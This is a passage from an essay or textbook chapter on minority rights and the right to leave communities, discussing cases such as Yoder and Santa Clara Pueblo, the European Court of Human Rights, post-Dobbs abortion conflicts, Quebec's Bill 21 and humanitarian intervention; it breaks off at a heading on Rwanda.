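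In Wisconsin v. Yoder, Justice Douglas wanted the children to be asked whether they wished to attend high school. Only 15-year-old Frieda Yoder had testified, and she agreed with her parents, so he voted to uphold her father's claim. He thought the lower court should also hear Vernon Yutzy and Barbara Miller, since a child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer". The majority answered that the state had prosecuted the parents and had never claimed that the parents were overriding their children's wishes. Asking would have taken little effort, because Wisconsin had only 256 Amish children of school age. But it might not have revealed much, since a 14-year-old who has never attended high school and lives with her parents is poorly placed to tell a judge that she wants to go.

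The Court kept the exemption narrow. Burger wrote that someone who rejected modern society for philosophical reasons, as Henry Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would have no claim, and that few other religious groups could match the Amish record. *Freedom of Religion and Children* (LaFollette, 1989) discusses a Tennessee case in which fundamentalist parents wanted to keep their children from school readers containing ideas contrary to their faith. The parents lost on appeal in 1987. Their claim differed from that of the Amish, who mainly wanted to be left alone, because they were asking public schools to work around their beliefs.

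### Members whom a community excludes

Julia Martinez belonged to Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico with about 1,200 members on its reservation. In 1941 she married a Navajo man. Two years earlier the tribe had adopted a rule that gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Her children grew up on the reservation and spoke its language, Tewa, but they could not vote in tribal elections, hold secular office or inherit her home, and they had no right to stay on the reservation after she died.

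In the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, Congress required tribes to give everyone within their jurisdiction the equal protection of tribal laws. But in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Martinez could not sue the tribe or its governor in federal court to enforce that requirement. The act explicitly provided a federal remedy only for people whom a tribe had detained. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that Congress had wanted to protect tribal self-government as well as individual rights, and had deliberately left other disputes to the tribes. Justice White, the only dissenter, objected that Santa Clara's council held both legislative and judicial power, so Martinez would have to take her complaint to the body that had made the rule she was challenging.

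White's objection is strong, because a right against a government is worth little if that government decides whether it has violated the right. But the tribe's position differs from the Southern states' after Reconstruction. Tribes governed themselves before the United States existed, and federal officials had spent generations trying to break up their lands and cultures. The trial judge in the Martinez case warned that overruling the tribe could "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". The legal scholar Judith Resnik points out that federal policy encouraged tribes to adopt written constitutions and membership rules in the 1930s. This supports Zucker's argument that states help create the vulnerability they later offer to remedy.

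A right to leave did not help the Martinez children, because they wanted to stay. Indianz.com's *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012) reports that members voted overwhelmingly to change the policy that year. Defenders of self-government can point out that the tribe itself corrected the rule, though the change came 34 years after the ruling and more than 70 years after the rule was adopted.

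### Leaving a Hutterite colony with nothing

Hutterites, who also descend from the Anabaptists, hold all property in common. When some members of a Manitoba colony joined another church, the colony expelled them, and they asked for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) because the colony held its property in trust for members of the Hutterite church. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion and that a church cannot make rules that deprive its members of that freedom.

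The legal scholar Alvin Esau writes in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* (2003) that a Hutterite may work at the colony from childhood, but someone who leaves or is expelled has no claim to anything except a gift, and may have only the skills the colony taught. Members also have no wages to save. In a 1975 tax case that applied the *Hofer* ruling, a Canadian appeal court, in reasons given by Judge Thurlow, treated members as entitled only to their subsistence and the farm's profits as belonging to the trustees.

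Canadian courts require a fair procedure for expulsions. In *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada set aside the expulsion of several men because the colony had not given them proper notice. According to Esau, the colony then gave notice and expelled them again, and a Manitoba court upheld the second expulsion. Only baptised men vote at colony meetings, so women have no formal say in expulsions.

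The colonies had a good reason for the rule, because paying every departing member a share could force them to sell land and might eventually end common ownership. But large groups with lawyers could obtain a share that individuals could not. When the Hutterite church in Manitoba split in the 1990s, the leaders of the two factions agreed to divide the disputed colonies' assets in proportion to each faction's numbers.

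### Kukathas and Okin on the right to leave

Chandran Kukathas would accept most of these outcomes. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he argued that the basic liberty is freedom of association. In his view, a community has authority over its members because they acquiesce in it, and their right to leave protects them. The community need not respect free speech or equality internally. He added that leaving is a real option only if a wider society is open to those who leave.

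Kukathas thinks people can be free to leave a community even if leaving is hard, just as a person may be free to resign from a job she cannot afford to lose. He does not require communities to make leaving easier, mainly because he distrusts the state. An authority strong enough to make every community treat its members well could also impose the majority's prejudices on all of them, and the Australian governments that took Aboriginal children from their families believed they were rescuing the children. What happened in Utah partly supports his view, because Congress set out to protect women there and ended up taking away their right to vote.

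The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that the people most likely to need the right of exit are often the least able to use it. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger and with less say in the choice of spouse, and grow up believing that their duty is to serve their families. She also thought it unfair to tell a woman that she can have equality only if she gives up her relatives, language and religion, when men who dislike a rule may be able to stay and change it.

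A credible threat to leave helps even those who stay, because a husband or a council of elders has more reason to listen to someone who could go. If women cannot leave as easily as men, they therefore bargain from a weaker position at home. Kukathas can answer that outside interference may make a community more defensive, as probably happened in Utah for a time. But his comparison with a job fails for children, because an employee chose her employer, normally as an adult.

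### What leaving requires

A person who wants to leave needs some knowledge of life elsewhere, the money or skills to survive there, and a place that will take her in. She must also be able to imagine leaving and not believe that she will lose her soul by doing so. The communities differ a good deal on these points.

| | Mormon Utah | Amish | Hutterites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of life elsewhere | Good among adult converts, poorer among those born there | Basic schooling and dealings with neighbours, but no high school | Limited by life on the colony |
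| Money and skills | Plural wives had weak legal claims on their husbands | Farm and craft skills, but no diploma | No property and no savings |
| Somewhere to go | Remote until the railway arrived in 1869 | Towns nearby | Towns nearby, but no home in them |
| Ability to imagine leaving | Many believed that salvation depended on obedience | Easier before adult baptism, after which the church may shun those who leave | Leaving means giving up the only life most have known |

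None of these communities locked its members in, so all of them pass Kukathas's legal test. The Hutterite rule is the hardest to defend even on his terms, because the colony keeps the value of a leaver's decades of work. It could pay leavers a modest sum for resettlement without dividing the farm, which would help a poor member far more than a formal right to leave. The Amish make leaving easier by letting people decide on baptism in late adolescence, and someone who leaves before being baptized can usually keep in touch with her family.

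To meet Okin's conditions, a state would have to make sure every child could easily imagine another life. That would mean controlling much of what children learn, and some communities would not survive it. Basic schooling is easier to justify than an attempt to make all ways of life equally attractive, because children need to read and calculate wherever they end up. White made roughly this distinction in *Yoder*, although it is hard to settle on principle whether compulsory schooling should end at 14 or 16.

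There is little direct evidence about people who leave. More recent estimates suggest that at least 85 percent of Amish children join the church as adults, a higher share than Hostetler's figure implied for his Pennsylvania congregation. Amish life may have become more appealing, with more jobs in small businesses as farmland has grown scarce, or separate schools may have made leaving harder. A retention rate cannot distinguish between these explanations because it counts both people who are content to stay and people who are trapped.

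Some people who left such communities have made the argument that Burger called speculative. A couple who had left a Hasidic community near Montreal sued Quebec for failing to ensure that they received a basic secular education, and said their schooling had left them badly prepared for work outside it. A judge rejected the case in 2020, partly because the province had since tightened its rules.

Some people who leave polygamous sects are forced out. If a community has 100 men and 100 women, and 20 of the men each marry three women, only 40 women remain for the other 80 men. The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, which broke with the main church over polygamy, expelled hundreds of teenage boys from its towns on the Utah–Arizona border in the early 2000s, often for offences such as watching films or talking to girls. Many had little schooling and no money.

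Harsh laws had made it harder for members of such sects to seek help. In 1953 Arizona police raided one of these towns and took more than 200 children from their families, some for up to two years. The raid left people there afraid of the authorities for decades. In 2020 Utah reduced polygamy between consenting adults from a felony to a minor offence comparable to a traffic violation, but kept heavy penalties for coercion and abuse. Supporters argued that women would be more willing to report violence if they and their families no longer risked prison by doing so. Some former members opposed the change because they thought it would make the sects look respectable.

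## The European Convention on Human Rights: a common floor with room for national differences

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a court in Strasbourg judges how 46 states treat the people in their territory. The first members signed it in 1950, soon after Nazi rule ended and communist governments took over eastern Europe. A member state keeps its laws, customs and church arrangements, but must guarantee the same list of rights to everyone under its authority. In Santa Clara Pueblo, Julia Martinez could complain only to the council that had made the rule she objected to, whereas a European with a similar complaint can take it to judges from other countries.

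### Agreeing on a list

Most of the Convention's rights came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in Paris on 10 December 1948. Forty-eight states voted for it and none against. Eight abstained: the Soviet Union, Belarus, Ukraine, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa (Malay Mail, 2023). Yemen and Honduras were absent.

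According to EBSCO, South Africa objected to the Universal Declaration's provisions on racial discrimination, and Saudi Arabia objected to those on women's rights and the right to change one's religion. Other Muslim governments disagreed with the Saudis. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, quoted the Qur'an to defend the right to change religion. The Soviet bloc wanted more emphasis on economic and social rights, and its delegates complained that the text ignored the sovereignty of states. Western governments worried that their colonies would use the declaration against them. Most of Africa and much of Asia had no vote because Europeans still ruled them.

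The French philosopher Jacques Maritain gave the best-known account of how people with such different beliefs could agree. As National Catholic Register's *Human Rights and the Truth About Man* quotes him, they could agree on which rights to protect "provided no one asks us why". He was describing discussions at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and not among the declaration's drafters, as people often assume. The anthropologist Mark Goodale describes UNESCO's separate inquiry in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). In 1947 UNESCO sent out at least 150 questionnaires on the philosophical basis of human rights and received about sixty replies. Most members of the UN commission responsible for the declaration had never heard of the inquiry, and the commission voted 8 to 4 not to distribute its report.

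Maritain's remark still fits what happened at the UN. A Catholic could oppose torture because God made each person, and a socialist could oppose it because workers had suffered it, without either having to convert the other. This resembles Rawls's overlapping consensus, but the agreement covered little more than the wording. Someone has to interpret words such as "life" and "religion", and people who accept a right for different reasons are likely to interpret it differently in hard cases.

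The American Anthropological Association doubted that even the list could be universal. In a 1947 statement, written mainly by Melville Herskovits, it asked how the declaration could avoid expressing only the values of western Europe and America. It argued that people develop through their culture, that scientists had found no way to rank cultures, and that a universal standard therefore had to include the freedom to live by one's own traditions. This was a reasonable worry while colonial rule was still in place. But the anthropologist Julian Steward replied that his colleagues had to either tolerate everything or fight intolerance in all its forms. In 1999, the association adopted a new declaration supporting human rights.

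### From a list to a court

The Universal Declaration was not legally binding. The Convention's drafters took about a dozen of its civil and political rights, left out most of the economic ones, and provided for a court to enforce the rights they kept. A person who believes a state has violated one of these rights must first try that state's own courts, and then has four months to apply to the Court in Strasbourg. Seven judges hear an ordinary case, and a Grand Chamber of seventeen hears the most important ones. The Court can find a violation and award compensation, but it cannot strike down a national law. Article 46 obliges the state to comply with the judgment, which may mean changing the law.

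At first, states could choose whether to let individuals apply. Britain agreed in 1966 and France in 1981, and since 1998 every member has had to accept individual applications. This is a large change from the settlement of 1648, under which a persecuted Lutheran needed a prince to take up his cause.

Some of the Convention's rights are absolute. Article 3 forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, with no exception even in war. In 2002 a Frankfurt police officer threatened a kidnapper, Magnus Gäfgen, with severe pain unless he revealed where he had hidden an eleven-year-old boy. The police hoped the boy was alive, but Gäfgen had already killed him. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held that the threat was inhuman treatment, whatever the officer's motive.

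Privacy, religion, expression and assembly are qualified rights. A state may restrict them if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as public safety or the protection of morals, and is "necessary in a democratic society". In judging necessity, the court gives national authorities some leeway, which it calls the margin of appreciation.

The leading case on this leeway concerned *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren with a 26-page section on sex. English magistrates fined its London publisher, Richard Handyside, £50 in 1971 and ordered his copies destroyed, though the book circulated freely in much of Europe. The European court ruled against him in 1976 by 13 votes to 1. It found no uniform European conception of morals and thought national authorities were better placed than international judges to decide how to protect children.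 But it kept the final decision for itself, and it added that freedom of expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

The margin narrows where most European states agree, or where a restriction affects an intimate part of someone's life. In 1981 the court held that Northern Ireland could not make sex between consenting men a crime, although many people there thought it deeply immoral. By then, most member states no longer punished it. The floor can therefore rise without an amendment to the treaty, and a state may be bound by a rule it would never have accepted in 1950.

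The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti objected in 1999 that the margin fails the people who most need an international court. When a majority restricts a minority's practices, its own politicians have already judged the restriction necessary, so deferring to them defeats the purpose of outside review. The court's 2014 decision to uphold France's ban on covering one's face in public supports his objection. Only Belgium had a similar national law, but the court accepted that seeing each other's faces was part of "living together". The best defence of the margin is that the court has no police, and governments might leave if it allowed them no room. This is a sound reason for the court to be cautious in general, but it does little to protect a small and unpopular minority.

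### Unexecuted judgments and the expulsion of Russia

The Committee of Ministers, which consists of representatives of the member governments, supervises how states carry out the European Court of Human Rights' judgments. The judges have no part in this, as the Court's *Overview 2025* explains. At the end of 2025, 3,889 cases against current members still awaited full implementation, according to the committee's annual report, *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions* (Council of Europe, 2026). Of these, 1,162 were leading cases, which usually reveal a structural problem such as bad prison conditions, and 526 of those had been open for more than five years. The committee closed 949 cases during the year and received 921 new ones.

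Some cases stay open because reforming prisons or courts takes years, but others stay open because governments refuse to comply. Turkey has kept the philanthropist Osman Kavala in prison since 2017, despite a 2019 judgment requiring his release. The committee took Turkey back to court in 2022 and won, and it discussed the case at every meeting in 2025. Azerbaijan stopped answering the committee in March 2025, with 397 cases open.

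The Council of Europe, the organisation responsible for the Convention, can also expel a member. It excluded Russia in March 2022, as Agence Europe reports, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Russia stopped being a party to the Convention that September. The court still rules on what Russia did before then, but the Russian government no longer takes part. At the end of 2025 Russia had 3,025 cases open, almost 44 percent of the committee's caseload, and owed more than €3 billion in compensation and interest. Russians can no longer complain to the court about anything their government has done since September 2022. They may not have lost much in practice, because their government was already ignoring judgments it disliked, but its domestic critics lost one of the few courts willing to hear them.

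### The dispute over migration

The Convention contains no right to asylum. But since 1989 the court has held that Article 3 forbids states from sending anyone to a country where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. Article 8, on private and family life, can also prevent the deportation of a foreigner with strong ties to the country. In *V.N. and Others v. Sweden*, Schultz and Vedsted-Hansen (2026) describe an open letter by nine states in May 2025 and a joint statement by 27 that December, both seeking more freedom to deport people the states considered dangerous. According to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states step up pressure on European Court*, the states complained that the case law too strictly limited whom they could expel.

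On 15 May 2026 all 46 members adopted a joint declaration at Chișinău, in Moldova. It has no legal force, but Jha (2026), in *Soft Words, Hard Borders*, argues that governments spent months on it because it could influence how judges interpret the law. Thym (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, describes it as a selection of the court's own more restrictive statements, which leaves earlier judgments standing. He sees the most room for change under Article 8, where parliaments might set general rules on deportation and the court might accept them as within the margin of appreciation. Article 3 contains an absolute right, which can't be balanced against other interests, so states can argue only about what it requires. Thym thinks some adjustment might save the system, given a real risk that Britain will withdraw after its next election.

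Thym expected the first test to be a set of cases about the border with Belarus, which had encouraged or forced migrants to cross to destabilise its neighbours. The Grand Chamber decided them on 24 November 2026. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026), a state facing such tactics need not check whether Belarus would give a person a proper asylum hearing. But before returning anyone, it must identify people who are evidently vulnerable, for example because of age, illness or disability, and those with a specific basis for claiming an immediate threat to life or risk of serious ill-treatment.

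The judges found that Latvia violated Article 3 by returning children and the relatives with them, but not by returning other adults. They found that Poland violated it by removing one Afghan despite an interim order from the court. By 11 votes to 6, they found that Lithuania did not violate it by removing a group of Cubans.

The ban on inhuman treatment is formally still absolute, but border guards now have to investigate less, and migrants generally have to supply the evidence themselves. The judges promised to consider good reasons for missing evidence, which will help people who later reach a lawyer but probably not someone whom guards send back through a forest the same night. States got much of what they wanted, at least where a hostile neighbour is organising the crossings.

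### Abortion and the meaning of "everyone"

In the migration disputes, nobody denied that the migrants had rights. Abortion is harder because people disagree about moral status, meaning whether a fetus is the kind of being whose treatment matters for its own sake. Article 2 protects "everyone's right to life" without defining "everyone".

Opponents of abortion generally believe that a human being exists from conception and that no later change, such as birth, matters enough to make killing acceptable before it. The philosopher Don Marquis argued in 1989 that killing is wrong mainly because it takes away the victim's future, and that a fetus has a future like ours. Many defenders of abortion rights reply that an early fetus has no consciousness and so no interests, while a pregnant woman has both. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1971 that even if the fetus is a person, its right to life does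 not include a right to use someone else's body. Others think the fetus's claims grow stronger as pregnancy advances.

People on each side can therefore see an internal minority that the other side's law fails to protect. One side sees unborn children whom the state allows doctors to kill, and the other sees women whom the state forces to give birth. A common floor could protect either group, but not in a way both sides would accept.

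The Strasbourg court has mostly let states decide when the right to life begins. In 1991 Thi-Nho Vo, six months pregnant, went to a Lyon hospital for a check-up. A doctor confused her with another patient named Vo, tried to remove a contraceptive coil she did not have, and ended a pregnancy she wanted. France's highest criminal court held that the homicide law did not cover a fetus. In *Vo v. France* (2004), the Strasbourg court ruled by 14 votes to 3 that France had not violated Article 2, which protects the right to life. It thought it neither desirable nor possible to decide in the abstract whether an unborn child was a person, and left each state room to decide when the right begins. It added that even if Article 2 applied to the fetus, France had met its obligations because Vo could have sued the hospital for damages.

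In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010) the interests of woman and fetus did conflict. The Irish constitution then gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, and abortion was legal only to save her life. Three women who had travelled to England for abortions complained. The court ruled 11 to 6 against A and B, who had ended their pregnancies for reasons of health and well-being. Most European states would have allowed both abortions at home, which would normally have narrowed Ireland's margin of appreciation. The majority declined to narrow it because Europe had no consensus on when life begins. The dissenters thought the majority had confused two questions, since states that disagreed about the fetus still largely agreed that the woman's interests could outweigh those of the fetus. The dissenters' argument was stronger if consensus is to count at all.

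The majority also relied on Irish law's protection of travel. In 1992 the attorney general had obtained an injunction to stop a 14-year-old rape victim from going to England for an abortion. The Irish Supreme Court lifted the injunction because she was suicidal, and voters then amended the constitution to protect the freedom to travel. This exit right let many Irish people keep a ban they believed in without forcing every woman to live under it. But A had to borrow €650 from a moneylender to travel, and an asylum seeker without travel papers might not have been able to leave. For anyone who thought the fetus had a right to life, the amendment still allowed it to be killed abroad. Irish voters repealed the ban in 2018 by about two to one.

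The court ruled unanimously for C, who had been in remission from cancer and feared for her life, because Ireland had no procedure for establishing whether she qualified for a legal abortion. It has imposed similar requirements on Poland. The court expects legal exceptions to abortion bans to work in practice, though it does not require states to permit abortion.

| Case | What happened | Why Poland lost |
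|---|---|---|
| *Tysiąc* (2007) | Doctors refused an abortion to a woman who feared going blind | She had no effective way to challenge them |
| *R.R.* (2011) | Doctors delayed genetic tests until a legal abortion was no longer possible | The delay denied her information she needed and humiliated her |
| *P. and S.* (2012) | Hospitals obstructed a 14-year-old who was pregnant after rape | She had a legal right to an abortion that officials made very hard to use |
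| *M.L.* (2023) | A hospital cancelled an abortion after Poland's constitutional court struck down the exception for fetal abnormality | Judges with irregular appointments had taken part in that ruling |

The Committee of Ministers was still examining all four cases in 2025, eighteen years after the first judgment. In November 2025 the Strasbourg court ruled against Poland again, in *A.R. v. Poland*, because the government's delay in publishing the constitutional ruling had left a pregnant woman unsure of the law.

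### The United States after *Dobbs*

For almost fifty years, *Roe v. Wade* (1973) protected abortion throughout the United States until the fetus could survive outside the womb. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* and returned the question to elected legislatures. About a dozen states then banned nearly all abortions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote separately that a state could not stop its residents from travelling to another state for an abortion.

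Abortion pills made travel less necessary but worsened the conflict between states. A doctor in New York can prescribe them online to a patient in Texas and mail them. Eight states passed shield laws that protect such doctors wherever the patient lives, mainly by forbidding their own officials to help with another state's prosecutions or lawsuits. By the end of 2024, according to the Society of Family Planning, doctors were providing more than 12,000 abortions a month under these laws.

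In January 2025 a Louisiana grand jury indicted a New York doctor, Margaret Carpenter, for allegedly prescribing abortion pills that a mother obtained for her pregnant daughter. New York's governor refused to extradite her. The refusal had a fairly strong legal basis, because the Constitution's extradition clause covers people who flee a state, and Carpenter had not been in Louisiana. A Texas judge also ordered her to pay more than $100,000 in a civil case, and a New York county clerk refused to register the judgment. The legal basis for the clerk's refusal is more doubtful, since states must normally honour each other's judgments, with an old exception for penalties. Texas sued the clerk. In January 2026 California's governor refused to send another doctor to Louisiana. Since December 2025, a Texas law has let private citizens sue for at least $100,000 when someone sends abortion pills into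 the state.

As in the conflicts over fugitive slaves, each state believes the other is interfering inside its borders. Louisiana officials think New York is protecting someone who helps kill unborn children in Louisiana, while New York officials think Louisiana is trying to imprison a doctor for care that was legal where she gave it. Ireland avoided most of this because it did not try to prosecute English doctors, who treated their patients in England. A rule based on where the abortion takes place worked fairly well when a woman had to go to a clinic, but the states disagree about where a doctor who posts pills is practising.

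### An override in Canada and withheld money in Hungary

Judges in Strasbourg decide when a state may depart from what most others do. Canada lets legislators decide this for many rights, because several provincial premiers would not otherwise have accepted its 1982 Charter of Rights. Under section 33, the "notwithstanding clause", Parliament or a provincial legislature can declare that a law applies despite Charter guarantees such as religious freedom and equality. The declaration expires after five years unless legislators renew it.

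Quebec used this power in 2019 for Bill 21, which bans teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. Supporters regard the ban as the neutrality a state owes its citizens, in a province where the Catholic Church once ran most schools and hospitals. In *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, Macfarlane (2026) argues that the law plainly targets religious minorities, and that Quebec implicitly admitted this by invoking the override before anyone had challenged the law.

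On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada largely upheld Quebec's Bill 21. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, reports that all seven judges agreed on one violation, applying the law to members of the legislature, because the override does not cover democratic rights. Three of the seven would have gone further under section 28, which guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women. Calgary Dispatch's *Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec’s Bill 21* (2026) explains that courts can still declare that a law violates the Charter even while the override keeps it in force. Such a declaration does not let a teacher wear her headscarf in class, but it makes it harder for a government to claim that it has respected her rights. In March 2027 the court will hear a case from Saskatchewan largely about these declarations.

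Rovinsky argues in *The Charter's Missing Safeguard* (2026) that the Canadian compromise relied on voters to punish misuse of the override, which they will not do when a majority wants the restriction. The margin of appreciation can also leave a majority's restrictions in place. In 2001 the Strasbourg court rejected a complaint from a Geneva teacher whose school had forbidden her headscarf. The Canadian method is at least more open, because legislators have to announce that they are setting rights aside and vote again within five years to keep doing so.

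The European Union, a separate organisation with 27 members, can withhold money from a member. It can also suspend a member's voting rights, but only if all the other governments first agree that the member is seriously breaching EU values. For years Poland and Hungary protected each other. In December 2022 the EU's governments suspended €6.3 billion of funding for Hungary over corruption. The European Commission, the EU's executive, withheld much more until Viktor Orbán's government restored the independence of the courts and met other conditions.

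Hungary passed judicial reforms in 2023, and that December the Commission released €10.2 billion, a day before a summit at which other leaders needed Orbán not to block membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament sued over the release, and in February 2026 an adviser to the EU's top court recommended annulling it. By then Hungary had permanently lost about €2 billion because it missed deadlines. Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, who had promised to meet the conditions and get the money released. Roughly €17 billion was still frozen, and Hungary had until 31 August 2026 to qualify for the part from the EU's pandemic recovery fund.

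Losing access to EU money gave Hungary's government a stronger reason to change than most Strasbourg judgments do. It probably also hurt Orbán with voters, though so did a weak economy and corruption scandals. But Hungary could use its veto to bargain for the money's release. The sanction also affected people who had no say in the offence, including students at more than twenty universities that the EU cut off from new exchange grants.

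### Do rights treaties change what governments do?

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared the records of 166 countries on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's place in politics over about four decades. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally did no better than similar countries that had not, and sometimes did worse. Hathaway suggested that ratification earns a government credit for good intentions, which can relieve the pressure on it to improve, while few treaties provide serious monitoring of what it does next.

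In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons argued that averages of this kind hide where treaties work. Local activists can quote a treaty as a promise, and local lawyers can use it in their arguments. She found the largest effects in countries that were partly democratic or changing their form of government. People in stable democracies mostly had the rights already, and people in secure dictatorships could not safely demand them.

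Another political scientist, Christopher Fariss, questioned the data. Most ratings of governments rely on yearly reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, whose researchers have become better at finding abuses and stricter about what counts as abuse. Suppose police torture 100 people in 1980 and monitors learn of 30 cases. In 2010 the police torture 50 people and monitors learn of 40. The reports would show an increase even though torture had halved.

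In a 2014 paper, Fariss combined these ratings with records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers revise as evidence emerges. He also allowed the standard behind the ratings to change over time. He estimated that governments' respect for people's physical safety had improved since the 1980s, and that countries that ratified the UN convention against torture had better records than others, reversing the earlier finding. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that his result depended heavily on the mass-killing data. Mass killings have become rarer, but that does not show that police beat fewer prisoners. Even if Fariss is right about the trend, governments that already intend to stop torture may be more likely to ratify.

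Few of the treaties in these studies have a court like Strasbourg's. In a 2014 paper on that court's gay and transgender rights judgments, Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten found that a ruling against one state made other European states more likely to change their laws, even though they were not legally bound by it. The effect was especially large in countries where public support for gay people was low but national judges could use the Strasbourg ruling to strike down a law.

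## Humanitarian intervention from Bangladesh to Libya and after

The European Convention binds only governments that agreed to it, and when Russia stopped complying, the other members could do little except expel it. Humanitarian intervention is a much harsher remedy, in which states use force in another state, without its consent, to stop grave abuse of the people there. France and Sweden could claim a right to intervene in Germany after 1648 because the emperor and princes had accepted a treaty that provided for it. No general treaty gives states such a right today, and governments disagree about whether the right exists without one.

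### Vitoria, Grotius and Mill

In 1539 the theologian Francisco de Vitoria lectured at Salamanca on Spain's claim to rule in the Americas. He argued that the Spanish could not justly make war on the Indians for rejecting Christianity, but could use force to save innocent people from human sacrifice. He thought this held even if the whole community approved of the practice, because people had no right to hand over themselves or their children to be killed. In 1550 Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used the same argument to defend the conquest. Bartolomé de las Casas, a bishop who had seen the conquest himself, answered that war killed far more innocent people than human sacrifice did.

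The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius reached a similar position in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). He thought that subjects normally had no right to rebel, but that a foreign ruler could fight on their behalf against an exceptionally cruel tyrant. He knew that ambitious rulers would use this as a pretext, but argued that a right does not lapse because wicked people abuse it, just as honest sailors need not stay ashore because pirates also sail.

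John Stuart Mill, who wanted outsiders to leave Mormon Utah alone, made the best-known case for restraint between nations in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859). He argued that a people unable to overthrow its own tyrant would soon lose any freedom that foreigners won for it, because it would lack the determination to keep it. He made an exception where a foreign army was propping up the tyrant, as Russia's had in Hungary in 1849, since the people might have won if both sides had been left to themselves. He also thought outsiders could impose a compromise in a civil war that neither side seemed able to win. He did not apply the rule to peoples he called barbarous, which let him defend British conquests in India.

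Mill's main argument applies better to an ordinary dictatorship than to a massacre, because people may learn to govern themselves by struggling for their freedom, but only if they survive.

### The UN Charter and the Genocide Convention

Hitler broke up Czechoslovakia in 1938 while claiming to protect its German minority. The states that founded the United Nations seven years later had good reason to distrust such claims. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. This ban has two clear exceptions. A state may defend itself against armed attack, and the Security Council may authorise force under Chapter VII to deal with a threat to peace. The council has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto a decision.

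Article 2(7) also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but this does not limit the Security Council's enforcement powers under Chapter VII. In the 1990s the council began to treat famine and massacre inside one country as threats to international peace, so it can now authorise a rescue if no permanent member vetoes it. Some lawyers argue that a brief rescue without the council's approval is also lawful, because it takes no territory and leaves the state independent. Most governments reject this reading, and it fits poorly with the drafters' wish to close loopholes.

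The General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention on 9 December 1948, the day before the Universal Declaration. The convention defines genocide as killing and certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. It leaves out political groups and social classes, so it covers only a small part of what the Khmer Rouge later did in Cambodia. States that join the convention promise to prevent genocide as well as punish it, but the text only lets them ask the UN to act. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia had broken this promise by doing nothing to stop Bosnian Serb forces from killing some 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The judges added that a state may prevent genocide only by lawful means.

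### Three invasions in the 1970s

Between 1971 and 1979 three states invaded neighbours whose governments were killing huge numbers of their own people. None had the Security Council's approval.

| | India in East Pakistan (1971) | Vietnam in Cambodia (1978–79) | Tanzania in Uganda (1979) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuses before the invasion | The Pakistani army killed between 300,000 and 3 million people, by most estimates; about 10 million fled to India | The Khmer Rouge caused 1.5 to 2 million deaths among about 8 million people | Idi Amin's government killed perhaps 300,000 people in eight years |
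| Main reason the invader gave | Self-defence after Pakistani air raids, along with the flood of refugees | Self-defence against border raids | Self-defence after Uganda seized Tanzanian land |
| Result | East Pakistan became independent as Bangladesh | The Khmer Rouge lost power | Amin fled |
| Foreign response | The General Assembly called for withdrawal, but most states soon recognised Bangladesh | China invaded Vietnam; the Khmer Rouge kept Cambodia's UN seat | Mild criticism from some African states |
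| How long troops stayed | About three months | Over ten years | About two years |

India came closest to claiming a right of rescue. Its ambassador told the Security Council that India had the purest of motives and wanted to save the people of East Bengal from their suffering. But India rested its legal case mainly on self-defence. States voted 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and withdrawal. Vietnam maintained that Cambodian rebels had overthrown the Khmer Rouge while its own forces only defended the border, but hardly anyone believed this. Tanzania gave a similar account of the Ugandan exiles who marched with its army, and most governments did not challenge it.

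The Khmer Rouge were the worst of the three governments, yet their removal drew the harshest response, so the scale of the killing does not explain these reactions. Vietnam was a Soviet ally, and both China and Vietnam's non-communist neighbours feared its expansion. Its long occupation of Cambodia later strengthened its critics' case. Tanzania's removal of Amin drew less criticism because he had started the war and had few allies left.

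All three invasions ended mass killing by the government in power, but the civil war in Uganda in the early 1980s may have killed as many people as Amin had. The invaders also had strong reasons of their own to fight. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer nonetheless treats India's invasion as a good example of humanitarian intervention, because India's aims largely coincided with what the Bengalis were asking for. A rule requiring purely humanitarian motives would have ruled out all three invasions, and few governments seem willing to lose soldiers for strangers unless they have reasons of their own to fight.

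### Rwanda, 1994

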